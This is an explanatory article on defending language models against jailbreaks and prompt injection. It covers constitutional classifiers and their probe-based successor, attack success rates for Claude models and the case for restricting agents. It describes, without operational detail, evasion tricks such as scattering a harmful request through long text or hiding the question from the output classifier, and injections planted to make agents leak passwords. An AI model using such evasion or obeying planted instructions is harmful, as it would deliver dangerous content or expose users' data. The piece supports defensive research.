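A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Other steps translate and paraphrase them or add known jailbreak techniques, and an automated attacker generates more examples. Harmless examples are as important as harmful ones, because they teach the classifier not to block ordinary chemistry questions. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

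One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model generates it, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the output if the estimate passes a threshold.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test included techniques that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

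The evidence from human attackers concerns an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. The later, more practical version had not faced the same human test.

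### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses found in further testing of the older design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or get an answer that looked harmless because the classifier couldn't see the question. The new "exchange" classifier reads the question and answer together.

To save compute, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced those activations.

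Training the probe raises a problem with labels. Each exchange has one label, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and penalising the probe for saying so would teach it to flag harmless openings. Let z_t be the probe's score for harm at token t, averaged over 16 tokens. The training loss gives that token a weight of

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ),

with τ = 1. If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks most harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

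The table compares the designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs are relative to the older design.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Cost | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
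| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in added running cost. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final version would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the 2025 figure of 0.38 points suggests, because the older design, as rebuilt for this study, refused only 0.073% of traffic.

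The final version's lead in robustness is uncertain. At the older design's rate, attackers would find an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Across the three newer designs, attackers found eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is stronger evidence of improvement, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

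No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report an equivalent result for the final version.

Evading the older classifiers could also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but 32.3% when the questions and answers went through one evasion method and 49% when they went through another. The difference between the two methods suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

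### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Attacks that rarely succeed on the first attempt can succeed often when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The observed rates are lower, so some scenarios seem to resist repeated attacks much better than others.

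Robustness also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

Later results are much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that prompt-injection robustness improved more than any other area of agent safety tested. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

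The attacker succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample of real scenarios, an equally strong attacker might still breach as many as 2.3% of real ones, at 95% confidence. A stronger attacker could breach more, and the Gray Swan result shows that some injections still work outside the browser test.

### Retrain the model or restrict it?

Supporters of repeated retraining argue that it makes attacks harder and gives some protection against attacks the model wasn't trained on. The partial protection of Gemini's calendar tool supports this, as do the falling attack success rates for successive Claude models, although Anthropic changed much else between those models. OpenAI supports its case more with a description of its process than with published measurements.

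Critics reply that each round fixes the last attack but leaves attackers free to find another. They can point to the 12 broken defences and the 94.6% attack success rate against Gemini 2.5. Brave, a rival browser company, has warned that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection (Fortune, 2025). The developers concede much of this. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Shi and colleagues call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

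How much an imperfect defence helps depends on how many times an attacker must succeed to cause harm. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which making a weapon takes many steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is only 0.6%. Stealing a password, however, takes one success. If 10,000 agents read a prompt injection that works 1% of the time, about 100 users lose their passwords.

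For harms of the second sort, there is a strong argument for limits that don't depend on the model recognising an attack. An agent that isn't logged in to a bank can't transfer money, whatever instructions it reads. OpenAI recommends using its browser agent logged out where possible, and the agent asks for confirmation before actions such as purchases. Shi and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system. These limits make agents less useful, and confirmation works only if the user notices something is wrong.

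Adding another trained detector doesn't provide the same assurance. Nasr and colleagues got past all four detectors they tested, succeeding more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the other. Their attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can treat it differently. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside other protections, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Anthropic's classifiers have resisted attacks much better, but they cover a narrow set of topics, whereas the instructions that attackers plant for an agent can be as ordinary as a request to send an email.
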